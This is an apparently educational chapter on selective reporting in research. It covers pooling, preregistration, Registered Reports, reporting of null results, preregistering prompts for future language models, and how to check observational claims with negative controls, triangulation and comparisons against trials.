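The z-score formula shows why weak pooling is a problem. If most groups differ widely, τ is large and the correction almost disappears, even for the few pairs that are equal. In the simulation with 20 groups, eight pairs were equal, and eight independent comparisons with no correction have a 34% chance of at least one false positive. Uneven samples probably add to the problem because the model pulls a small group towards the average but hardly moves a large one, so two equal groups can end up with different estimates.

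Gelman and colleagues could answer that two groups are almost never exactly equal, but groups that differ by a negligible amount produce significant differences almost as often as equal groups do, and about half of those differences have the wrong sign. Ogle and colleagues propose an index of pooling strength, which is 0 when the model treats every group separately and 1 when it treats them all as the same. Researchers can use it to judge whether their model is likely to keep the error rate down or needs a further correction.

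Partial pooling is still the best default for estimating a set of similar effects, since it reduces exaggeration as well as false positives. But a researcher who has to guarantee an error rate, as in a trial that will decide whether a drug goes on sale, should use a method designed to do so. Pooling makes sense only if the effects are comparable. If one site ran a much better program than the others, the model will underestimate its effect unless it accounts for that difference.

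No correction works if the researcher applies it to only some of the comparisons. If someone tests twenty outcomes and reports three, the result will be misleading even if they divide the significance threshold by three or pool the three estimates, because readers need to know about all twenty.

### What a complete report contains

- The question, stated as a specific quantity to estimate, and the main analysis if there is one.
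- Every decision and its options, including the rejected ones, with reasons and the date when the researchers fixed the list.
- The number of specifications, the combinations removed as incompatible, and the sampling method if there were too many to run.
- An estimate and its uncertainty for every specification, in a curve or grid, and not only the share that are significant.
- The decisions that change the conclusion, with separate results for options that measure different things or adjust for different variables.
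- The result of any joint test, and the summary of the curve that the researchers had chosen for it in advance.
- Every outcome, subgroup and comparison that the researchers tested, whatever the result.
- The method used to correct or pool the comparisons, with the original estimates and standard errors next to the adjusted ones.
- The raw data and the code, so that readers can add an option the researchers missed.

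## Fixing the analysis and the decision to publish in advance

A multiverse analysis shows readers every reasonable choice. Researchers can instead settle on one analysis before they see the data, and a journal can agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results.

### What a preregistration has to contain

According to *Preregistration revolution* (2017), hindsight bias makes it easy for researchers to mistake an explanation they thought of after seeing the results for a prediction. A dated preregistration can show which it was, but only if it is detailed enough. Here are two invented plans for the flashcard study.

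| | Vague plan | Precise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Flashcards improve learning | Students assigned to flashcards will have a higher average score than those assigned to rereading |
| Main outcome | Test performance | Percentage of correct answers on the test four weeks after studying |
| Sample | About 100 students | 200 students, with no look at the results until all of them have finished |
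| Exclusions | Outliers | Only students who miss the four-week test |
| Adjustment | Relevant background variables | Score on a test before studying, and nothing else |
| Test | Comparison of the two groups | Linear regression, two-sided, with a threshold of .05 |
| Problems | Not mentioned | If more than 15% miss the test, a second analysis that fills in their scores by a stated method |
| Other results | Not mentioned | Next-day score and hours of study, reported whatever they show |

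Under the vague plan, the researcher could use the next-day test, the four-week test or their average, and could stop at 90, 100 or 110 students. If there are also three common rules for outliers, and the researcher could adjust for age, earlier grades, both or neither, the plan allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 analyses. The article could report any of them without departing from the plan. The precise plan allows one main analysis. It also makes clear what would count against the hypothesis, which Bem's precognition experiment did not do.

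A plan is precise enough if two people who have never spoken to the researcher would write the same analysis code from it. Many real plans are much less precise. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) cites a study in which people counting the hypotheses in preregistrations agreed as little as 14% of the time.

### Registering a study without planning the analysis

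A preregistration normally includes an analysis plan in psychology, but often doesn't in economics. In the American Economic Association's registry for randomized trials, researchers enter basic facts about each trial and can choose whether to include a plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this to separate the effect of registering a trial from the effect of planning its analysis. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021, and fitted a selection model to each group.

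| Trials | Articles | Chance that a null result is published, relative to a significant one |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 60% |
| Preregistered without an analysis plan | 39 | 48% |
| Preregistered with an analysis plan | 44 | 72% |

Brodeur and colleagues found that preregistration alone made no visible difference. Their selection model gave almost the same result for all 83 preregistered articles as for the other trials, and a caliper test at the 5% threshold showed a difference of only two percentage points (p = .45). Among preregistered trials, however, results close to the threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be statistically significant if the trial had an analysis plan.

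This is encouraging for analysis plans, but the evidence is fairly weak. Researchers chose whether to attach a plan, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. In the caliper test, trials with a plan did not differ significantly from trials that had not been preregistered, so part of the contrast comes from how poorly the 39 articles registered without a plan did. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered at any time before it ended. Only 29 articles had an entry from before the trial started.

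Precise descriptions of the outcomes did not clearly help either. Some registrations listed "health outcomes" rather than something specific, such as the incidence of cardiac arrest, but the caliper test at the 5% threshold found no significant difference between vague and specific entries (p = .27). One reason may be that about a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that were not in the registration. Brodeur and colleagues posted a plan for their own study, but they call the study exploratory because they can't prove that they posted the plan before running any analysis. The plan also did not include the comparison between trials with and without plans.

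Psychologists' preregistrations include plans, but they don't seem to have made positive results rarer. *Preregistration in practice* compares 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that were not. The preregistered studies more often included a power analysis, but they did not have a lower share of positive results or significantly smaller effects. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, suggest that vague plans and undisclosed departures from them may be the reason. Publication bias could also produce this pattern, even if every researcher followed a perfect plan.

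### How Registered Reports work

In the earlier example of 1,000 small flashcard studies, missing null results nearly doubled the average published effect even though nobody p-hacked. This could have happened even if every study had been precisely preregistered, because a plan controls what researchers do with their data but doesn't affect which studies they write up or which ones editors accept.

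With a Registered Report, a journal decides whether to publish a study before the results can affect the decision. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025) describes two stages of review.

At Stage 1, the researchers submit their introduction, methods and planned analysis before they collect new data or analyze existing data. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better measure while there is still time to change the study. Once everyone is satisfied, the journal gives an "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish the study whatever the results.

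At Stage 2, the researchers add the results and discussion. The reviewers check that the researchers did what they had promised competently and disclosed any departures. The reviewers can no longer ask for a different design or reject the article because the results are null. If something goes wrong during the study, the researchers are supposed to ask the editor, who can approve a change, send the change back to the reviewers or withdraw the acceptance.

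In the selection model, the format sets the publication rate for null results equal to the rate for significant ones, as long as the researchers finish and submit the study. The promise of acceptance gives them a reason to do so, which matters because most of the missing null results in the TESS survey experiments had never been written up. Researchers also have less to gain from p-hacking, since a significant result no longer improves the chance of publication.

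Some selection is still possible. A journal can favor certain topics at Stage 1. Syed and Frankenhuis acknowledge that editors who don't know the format sometimes make unreasonable demands at Stage 2. Researchers can also withdraw an article after seeing the results.

### Positive results in Registered Reports and ordinary articles

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens made the best-known comparison of the two formats, looking at the first hypothesis in each of a set of psychology articles. The results supported it in 96% of ordinary articles but only 44% of Registered Reports. The gap was similar for original research and replications.

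Registered Reports may have fewer positive results partly because they test hypotheses that are less likely to be true. Researchers who expect a null result have more to gain from guaranteed publication, and Scheel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out this explanation. But it can account only for the low rate in Registered Reports. If 46% of their hypotheses were true and the studies had 90% power, 44% of the results would be positive, which is quite believable. The 96% for ordinary articles is at least as hard to explain without selection as the 89.6% in the SCORE papers.

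The size of the gap is less certain, because Scheel and colleagues did not match the ordinary articles to the Registered Reports by journal or topic. They found the ordinary articles by searching for variations on the phrase "test the hypothesis". O'Mahony paired each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible, and counted all the hypotheses instead of only the first. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 78% of those in an ordinary article. This gap of 32 percentage points is still large, but much smaller than the 52 points that Scheel and colleagues found.

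Liu, Wang and colleagues published a newer comparison in 2025 that leaves out replications and gives 63% for Registered Reports and 86% for ordinary articles. Syed and Frankenhuis cite it with caution because of clear errors in the coding. Liu, Wang and colleagues classified only 89% of Registered Reports as preregistered, although all are by definition.

Parapsychology provides an unusual check because few scientists expect any of its hypotheses to be true. *Registered reports* analyzes 60 papers from an early trial of the format, on subjects such as extrasensory perception. In papers accepted in advance, 11 of 131 tests (8.4%) were significant, compatible with the 5% expected by chance alone. In the other papers, 66 of 232 tests (28.4%) were significant. Differences in topic did not explain the gap. If there is nothing to find in this field, most of the significant results in the ordinary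 papers came from selection or poor methods.

None of these studies assigned researchers to a format at random, so the exact effect of Registered Reports is unknown. But they very likely reduce selective reporting, and the evidence for them is considerably better than for preregistration alone. Pick and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

### A retracted paper on rigorous research

One direct test of these practices is whether studies that use them replicate. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), Protzko and colleagues described a project in which four laboratories each found four new effects, confirmed them in large, preregistered studies, and then tried to replicate their own and one another's findings. Of the replications, 86% gave a significant result in the expected direction. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the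 effect was on average 97% as large as in the original. The team, which included Leif Nelson and Brian Nosek, two leading advocates of preregistration, credited these results to large samples, preregistration and open methods.

They also wrote that they had preregistered all the analyses, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, compared the article with the project's records and found that the individual studies had plans but the analysis behind the claim in the title did not. The project had been designed largely to test whether effects shrink as researchers keep studying them.

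*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Besides the false statement about preregistration, the retraction notice listed incomplete reporting, and outcome measures and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement, but they disputed the other concerns.

The replications did take place, so the 86% is still worth knowing, but it should be read as an exploratory result. Even with a perfect plan, it would have been weak evidence for preregistration, because the study had no comparison group of laboratories working in the ordinary way. The laboratories also chose which effects to take forward after pilot studies, and they may have chosen strong ones.

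### Getting null results published

Most studies are not Registered Reports, so their null results have to be made public some other way. A 2007 US law requires those who run most trials of drugs and medical devices to post the results in a public registry, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Fines for not doing so can exceed $10,000 a day.

Many ignored the law for years. In a 2020 article in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, which the three researchers attributed to a lack of enforcement. The European Union has a similar rule, and in a 2018 audit Goldacre and colleagues found results for half of the trials that were due to report. Companies had posted 68% of theirs, while universities and other noncommercial sponsors had posted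 11%. Compliance may have changed since, but these figures show that a legal duty does not ensure reporting and that companies do not always have the worst record.

Outside medicine, publishing null results is mostly voluntary. Some journals, such as *PLOS ONE*, judge articles by whether their methods are sound, not whether their findings are exciting. Researchers can also post a manuscript as a preprint without an editor's approval. For trials in economics, Brodeur and colleagues mention a proposal for a short public report that gives the results of the original plan as far as possible, alongside a full article that may go in other directions. This report takes less work than an article and would provide the numbers needed for a meta-analysis.

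The harder problem is persuading researchers to use these outlets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* describes an experiment in which clinical psychologists read abstracts and judged those with nonsignificant results less likely to be submitted, read or cited. The association adds that psychology journals typically welcome such studies. If so, researchers are holding back results they could publish, and an in-principle acceptance would remove their doubt about whether a journal would take them.

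### Room for discovery

Many researchers worry that a fixed plan will stop them from noticing anything unexpected. Gelman and Loken write that they could never have formed their most important hypotheses in advance. Writing a detailed plan also takes effort, which is hardest for researchers with little time or money.

Researchers who preregister a study or submit a Registered Report can still add as many exploratory analyses as they like, provided they label them as unplanned. The abstract of a Registered Report can't mention only the exploratory findings. There is little sign that the format produces dull research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared Registered Reports with ordinary articles on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigor and found no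 difference in novelty or creativity.

A label marks a finding as tentative but doesn't test it. Researchers can test it by holding back part of the data. Suppose the researcher in the flashcard study has 200 students and sets aside the results of a random half without looking at them. The researcher tries many analyses on the other half and notices that flashcards seem to help only students with low grades. The researcher then preregisters one test of that idea and runs it on the held-back data. This test has a 5% chance of a false positive if the idea is wrong, however many analyses came before it.

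Locking away half the data reduces power. If the benefit is 4 points for everyone, the full sample of 200 has about 80% power to detect it, and half the sample has only 50%. The method fails if the researcher looks at the locked half early or uses it repeatedly, so it is safer for someone else to keep it. Since both halves come from the same group of students and the same test, a badly designed test would give misleading results in both halves.

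A second study with new participants avoids some of these problems. Gelman and Loken describe how Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant relationship between people's political attitudes and their performance on a perceptual task. Instead of publishing the finding, they repeated the study with a fixed plan and a large new sample. The replication had more than 99% power to detect an effect of the size first estimated, but it gave a p-value of .59. A relationship as large as the one they first found almost certainly does not exist, though a much smaller one could, because selection may have exaggerated the original estimate. Gelman and Loken suggest that psychologists run half as many original experiments and pair each with a preregistered replication.

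### Plans for data that already exist

A plan is less convincing when the researchers could already have seen the data. Gelman and Loken consider preregistration close to meaningless for public data they know well. Syed and Frankenhuis reply that researchers may know only part of a dataset, such as the early waves of a long-running survey but not the latest one, or its questions on income but not those on health. They recommend that every article reporting a preregistered analysis of existing data include a section on what the researchers already knew.

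Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews Stage 1 plans independently of any journal, uses a scale to grade studies by whether the data already exist and how much of them the researchers have seen. It gave Level 6 to a study for which none of the data yet existed. Readers usually have to trust the researchers about what they have seen, so a study at a low level deserves less confidence. Reviewers can also achieve less when the data already exist, because they may find a fatal flaw that can no longer be fixed.

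### Preregistering for the next language model

Studies that use language models have a version of this problem even when the human data are new. Researchers increasingly use a model to classify texts and then test a hypothesis on the results. They can keep changing the prompt or the model's settings until the result is significant, and each new run may take only minutes. An ordinary preregistration offers little protection, since they could have tried many versions before writing the plan.

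In June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed using a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister all of them, with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule should be clear enough for an outsider to apply to any new release.
3. Wait for the first eligible model that a company releases after that date.
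4. Run the planned analysis on that model.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. No one had tried to change these people's diets, so the later day should have had fewer calories about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as successful p-hacking if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or to pick the later day at least 53% of the time.

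Most of these false results, 17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, disappeared on the next model. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. When the first eligible model appeared six days later, six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed. In a further test with real differences added to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as the original model did when used again.

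The thresholds make these results hard to compare with ordinary p-hacking. With 100 pairs of diaries, a result needs to reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test, and only two of the 184 usable combinations did. The main finding is still useful: tuning a prompt on an old model gave almost no advantage on a new one. About 24% of all combinations passed the 53% mark, compared with 27% of those that had passed it on the previous model. The protocol would not help against an error that all models share, and two simple tasks are a narrow basis for a general rule.

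Waiting for a new model without committing to a plan would not be enough to prevent p-hacking. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be p-hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and a determined researcher could try many more. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days in the period Thomas and colleagues studied. A researcher could also preregister dozens of prompts separately and report only the one that worked. Some registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a set time.

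## Judging claims that only observational data can test

The most reliable check on a selected finding is a new study with a fixed plan, but for some questions nobody can run one. Gelman and Loken point out that researchers can't easily collect data on additional wars, financial crises or countries. Some experiments would be possible but unethical, such as exposing people to a pollutant to see whether they develop cancer. In these cases, researchers have to rely on observational data, which record what happened without anyone assigning people or countries to a treatment.

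Gelman and Loken's only recommendation for such fields is to analyze the existing data more fully. They suggest starting with all the relevant comparisons, not just the significant ones, and ideally estimating them together with partial pooling. They admit this is difficult in practice, because results can depend heavily on the model's assumptions when there are few comparisons. Data on six wars, for example, contain little information about how much wars differ, so the researcher's assumption about that largely determines how far partial pooling moves each estimate towards the average.

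Outsiders can often run the comparisons that an article left out. Political scientists, for example, typically work with public data such as election returns and roll-call votes, as Gelman notes on his blog. But even a complete set of comparisons will mislead if they all share the same error, as they often do with observational data.

### Why selection is harder to see

Experiments leave records because someone has to recruit participants and pay for the work, but analyzing a public data set may take an afternoon and leave none. Nobody keeps a list of abandoned analyses like the one TESS kept of its survey experiments.

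Dated plans are also rare. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies that used mostly observational data to imitate particular randomized trials, and only 17 had a publicly accessible protocol or registration. Even a dated plan is weaker evidence against selective reporting when the data already exist, because researchers could have analysed the data before writing the plan.

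Familiar data can also shape a hypothesis before anyone runs a test. An economist who knows which countries grew quickly after a reform is unlikely to propose a theory that contradicts their experience, so the theory is unlikely to fail a test against the same data.

Confounding adds an error unrelated to selection. It occurs when another factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose the flashcard researcher lets students choose how to study. Flashcards do nothing, but the students who choose them are more diligent and would have scored 1.5 points higher anyway. The standard deviation is still 10 points.

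| Students per group | Standard error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.63 | 66% |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | Almost 100% |

In a randomized experiment, the last column would be 5% in every row. Here, a larger sample makes a false conclusion more likely because it reduces the chance error but not the 1.5 points. The researcher can try to adjust for diligence, but *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions*, guidance from a US health research agency, warns that the usual adjustments assume researchers know all the confounders and have measured them validly.

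Several of the earlier checks therefore fail. Confounding produces very small p-values in any large data set, and *p-Curve and p-Hacking in Observational Research* shows that omitted confounders can create the pattern that counts as evidence of a real effect in a p-curve analysis. Combining many studies doesn't help if the same confounder affects all of them.

### A procedure for checking a claim

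1. Write down what the data would show if the claim were false.
2. Look for the results of all reasonable specifications, or run them.
3. Look for data that the original researchers did not use.
4. Test outcomes that the supposed cause can't affect.
5. Compare methods that are likely to be wrong in different ways.
6. Check how well the method does on questions that randomized trials have already answered.

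Readers who write down what they would expect to see if a claim were false often find that the main finding was likely either way. Suppose the claim is that red meat shortens lives. If people who eat a lot of it also smoke more and exercise less, they will tend to die younger even if meat is harmless. A reader might think that a study has an 80% chance of finding a higher death rate among heavy meat eaters if the claim is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. If the reader gave the claim a 50% chance of being true before the study, the finding raises that to only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.

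A better test is to look for a result that would be surprising if the claim were false. For instance, if a shortage forced everyone in one region to eat less meat, and death rates fell there but not in neighboring regions, the smoking habits of meat eaters would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### Red meat and mortality

In *Grilling the data*, Zeraatkar and colleagues asked how much the results of observational studies of red meat and death rates depend on the method of analysis. In 15 publications from an earlier systematic review, covering 24 groups of people, they found 70 different methods. The methods differed in the statistical model, the variables they adjusted for, and whether they treated meat consumption as a continuous quantity or divided it into categories.

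Such choices combine into thousands of possible analyses, according to a commentary in The Hospitalist, so Zeraatkar and colleagues drew a random sample of the reasonable ones. They ran these on data from 10,661 participants in an American health survey from 2007 to 2014 and plotted the estimates in order as a specification curve.

The results are hazard ratios, which compare death rates between groups. A ratio of 1.10 means that people who eat more unprocessed red meat die at a 10% higher rate, and 0.90 means a 10% lower rate.

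| Result | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Total | 1,208 |
| Hazard ratio below 1 | 773 (64%) |
| Hazard ratio of 1 or more | 435 (36%) |
| Significantly lower mortality | 40 (3.3%) |
| Significantly higher mortality | 8 (0.7%) |

The median hazard ratio was 0.94, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.83 to 1.05. A researcher could have used these data to publish a significant result in either direction and cited a precedent for every choice. About 4% of the results were significant, close to the 5% that chance would produce on average if red meat had no effect. The specifications overlap too much for that comparison to be a formal test, but the data give little support to a confident claim that red meat is harmful or protective.

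The American results are also weak evidence that red meat is harmless, because the sample of 10,661 people was small for an effect of the likely size. *Meat consumption and mortality* followed 448,568 Europeans, of whom 26,344 died. People who ate at least 160 grams of red meat a day had a hazard ratio of 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.28) compared with those who ate 10 to 20 grams. That study was 42 times as large as the American one. If everything else were equal, the same comparison in the American sample would have a standard error about 6.5 times as large and only about a 6% chance of detecting that hazard ratio. The two studies differ in other ways, so this figure is rough, but most specifications in the American study would probably have missed such an effect.

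The European result is also uncertain. After the researchers corrected for errors in measuring what people ate, only processed meat was significantly associated with mortality. *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat*, which combines evidence on six health outcomes, estimates that risk is lowest at zero grams a day, with an uncertainty interval of 0 to 200 grams. The evidence is therefore compatible with advice to eat none or to eat more than most people do.

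A specification curve can't settle whether confounding is responsible for a result. Zeraatkar and colleagues took their options from published studies, so a confounder that nobody had measured would be missing from all 1,208 specifications. Such a confounder could push the estimates either way. Meat will look more dangerous than it is if meat eaters smoke more than the survey recorded, and safer if illness makes people lose their appetite for it. A median of 0.94 could come from a harmless food, a slightly protective one, or a harmful one whose effect is hidden by confounding from illness.

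### Data the original researchers did not use

An independent data set can show whether a finding was a chance pattern in the original data. SCORE tested this on a large scale. Its teams collected new data for some replications and found existing data for others. Tyner and colleagues compare the two kinds of replication in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

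| Replications using | Papers | Significant in the original direction | Median original correlation | Median replication correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data | 98 | 47.8% | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Existing data | 66 | 51.4% | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Replications with new data and those with existing data succeeded at rates too similar to tell apart. Those with new data were 0.93 times as likely to succeed, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.34. Effects shrank much less in replications with existing data, but this may reflect the fields involved. Most psychology and business replications used new data, while most in education and sociology used existing data, and the original effects in education and sociology were small.

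These figures suggest that researchers can check for chance findings even when experiments are scarce. They don't show whether the findings are causal, since a second survey of meat eaters who smoke will be biased in the same way as the first.

New data are most useful when they come from a setting where the likely confounder works differently. If the rich eat the most meat in one country and the poor eat the most in another, wealth should distort the two estimates of meat's effect in opposite directions. An association that has the same direction in both countries is then hard to attribute to wealth.

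Researchers who study wars or financial crises can test a claim on older or more obscure cases, as long as they write down their prediction before they assemble the records. They can also wait for new cases. An economist, for example, can publish a prediction about the next recession now, with a rule for deciding whether it came true.

### Negative controls

Researchers can also check a negative control outcome, which is something the supposed cause can't affect. If the two are associated, something other than causation must be responsible. For example, researchers studying flu vaccination checked whether vaccinated people were less likely to go to the hospital with an injury, according to *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*. A flu vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, so a difference would suggest that vaccinated people were healthier or more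 careful from the start. Political scientists and economists use a similar check called a placebo test, as *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* explains.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a negative control outcome. The cause must have no effect on the control outcome, directly or indirectly, and the control must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. In a study of red meat and heart disease, accidental deaths might be a reasonable control. Diet is unlikely to cause many of them, but a generally risky way of life could contribute to both accidents and heart disease. Eye color would be useless because it meets only the first condition.

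Negative controls give researchers more choices, and so more opportunities for selective reporting. If a control has a hazard ratio of 1.08 and an interval from 0.97 to 1.20, researchers could call it reassuring because it isn't significant, or a warning because it suggests a bias of 8%. Bots and colleagues therefore want researchers to state beforehand what they will consider a null result. Fixing the list of controls in advance and reporting every one is also sensible.

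A single control can mislead even when the researcher reports it honestly. *Negative controls* points out that an association with the control may come from a measurement error that doesn't affect the main result. Two biases can also cancel out in the control but not in the main analysis.

One way around this is to use many controls and measure how wrong the method typically is. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* recommends 50 to 100. Its study of swine flu vaccines used 93, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. The paper favors this approach over expert judgment because, in its authors' experience, people severely underestimate the bias in observational studies, especially ones they designed.

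A recent study, *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, illustrates how much difference this can make. The researchers tested 22 negative controls with a strict significance threshold of .00625. Chance alone should rarely have produced even one significant result, but there were ten. After they widened their intervals to allow for the error they had measured, no result was significant, either for the controls or for the eight skin diseases studied.

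### Comparing methods with different biases

Triangulation means testing a claim with several methods that are likely to be wrong for different reasons. If they agree, no single bias can easily explain the result. Ten studies that all compare meat eaters with other people and adjust for the same variables are not triangulation, because a confounder they all leave out could bias all ten.

In research on alcohol and health, for example, comparing drinkers with nondrinkers can mislead because some people stop drinking when they become ill, which makes moderate drinking look healthy. Researchers can instead compare siblings who drink different amounts, which removes the influence of the childhood home and some of the influence of genes. But *Are there non-linear relationships between alcohol consumption and long-term health?* notes that researchers still have to measure whatever family members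 don't share, and may struggle to find enough families whose members drink different amounts. A third method compares people who have inherited gene variants that make alcohol unpleasant with people who haven't. Illness in later life can't change someone's genes, but this method fails if the variants affect health other than through drinking.

If moderate drinkers have a 15% lower death rate than nondrinkers in an ordinary comparison, but the difference disappears among siblings and in a genetic study, confounding is the most likely explanation. If it disappeared only among siblings, the explanation would be less clear, because errors in reported drinking distort the comparison more when siblings differ little in how much they actually drink.

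The direction of each method's bias matters more than the number of methods. Two methods that both exaggerate harm can both find a harm that doesn't exist. If one method probably exaggerates the harm and another probably understates it, the truth probably lies between their estimates. Researchers should choose the methods and write down the expected direction of each bias before they see any results, because afterwards they can always find a reason to dismiss the method whose result disagrees.

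### How observational methods do when trials exist

Where randomized trials have answered a question, researchers can check whether an observational method would have given the same answer. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang and Schneeweiss used American insurance records to do this for 32 drug trials (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023).

For each trial, the team looked for patients who met the trial's entry rules and had just started one of the drugs. It then matched patients who took different drugs but had been about equally likely to receive either one, judging by more than 100 recorded characteristics. The team registered every protocol before comparing outcomes.

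| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closely imitated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The team picked trials it could plausibly imitate with insurance records, and didn't decide which imitations were close until it had seen the results. The correlation also depends on a few trials, since removing one or two possible outliers gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

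In SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular problems was 1.00, meaning no effect, but the insurance records gave 0.65 before matching and 0.81 after it (confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86). Matching removed only part of the error, and the large sample made the wrong answer look precise. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected trouble because the comparison drugs were much cheaper, so patients' wealth probably influenced which drug they received. Insurance records contain little information about wealth.

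In a lung disease trial called IMPACT, the treatment reduced flare-ups (0.85), but the database study found a significant increase (1.13). The result for pneumonia, the negative control, had shown no sign of a problem. One likely reason for the disagreement is that patients had to give up their usual medication when they joined the trial, which rarely happens in ordinary care. The two studies therefore measured somewhat different effects, which a negative control can't detect. Across the project, 29 of 35 control outcomes were as expected. Of the six trials whose controls failed, five still agreed closely with the database result.

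In *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials*, Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) argue that such design differences account for most of the disagreement. Among 29 of the pairs, three differences explained nearly all the variation beyond chance: stopping earlier medication, starting treatment in the hospital, and using drugs that take a long time to work. But they chose these three by comparing 1,024 models on only 29 pairs, and called the analysis exploratory. In the larger review by Wang and colleagues, which covers 106 pairs including most of those 29, stopping earlier medication made no difference on average, and the best combination of factors explained only about 10% of the variation.

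The larger review also found a weaker correlation between observational and trial results, 0.58. The two kinds of study gave almost the same effect on average, but only 59% of the observational estimates were within 20% of the trial's. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews of drug research, also reports little difference on average but large differences in individual comparisons. Agreement on average is therefore weak evidence that any single observational study is accurate.

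Even these figures may be too favorable. Researchers who imitate a published trial usually know what result they are supposed to get, and Wang and colleagues say that selective reporting can't be ruled out. They cite a study of 16 topics on which observational research came before the trials and exaggerated the benefit of treatment on mortality by a factor of 1.31. Those older studies also had weaker designs, so not knowing the trial results may not be the main reason they were less accurate. RCT-DUPLICATE provides a small test, because its team completed two analyses before the trials reported, and both matched the trial results.

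None of this evidence covers diet. Wang and colleagues excluded lifestyle changes because they are hard to standardize and measure. Insurance records show which drug a patient collected and when, but most studies of diet depend on what people remember eating. Observational studies of diet are therefore likely to do worse than those of drugs.

### Adding the method's error to an estimate

A published confidence interval accounts only for chance error. If negative controls or past trials show how far a method's estimates tend to be from the truth, a reader can add that error to the interval. The calculation uses logarithms so that doubling a risk and halving it are changes of equal size.

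Suppose a large observational study reports a hazard ratio of 1.10, with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.16, and the method's own error has a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale.

1. Take the logarithm of the estimate: ln(1.10) = 0.095.
2. Find the standard error from the interval: (ln 1.16 − ln 1.04)/3.92 = 0.028.
3. Combine the two errors: √(0.028² + 0.10²) = 0.104.
4. Calculate the new interval: 0.095 ± 1.96 × 0.104, or −0.108 to 0.299.
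5. Convert back to hazard ratios: 0.90 to 1.35.

The new interval includes the possibility that the exposure is harmless, which the original interval seemed to rule out. More data would hardly help, because even an infinitely large study would have an interval from 0.90 to 1.34.

The value of 0.10 is illustrative but realistic. In the study of stress and skin disease, the researchers expected 95% of results for unaffected outcomes to fall between 0.88 and 1.18, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.075. The hazard ratios from RCT-DUPLICATE imply about 0.15 after subtracting chance error in both the trials and the database studies, though this includes differences between their research questions.

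| Standard deviation of the method's error | Interval for a hazard ratio of 1.10 |
|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1.04 to 1.16 |
| 0.075 | 0.94 to 1.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 to 1.35 |
| 0.15 | 0.82 to 1.48 |

This calculation assumes that the method is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. In *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, estimates for the negative controls averaged 1.18 to 1.31 in three databases instead of 1. When estimates are too high on average, the reader should divide by the average error before widening the interval. With an average error of 1.18, an estimate of 1.10 would correspond to a true hazard ratio of about 0.93.

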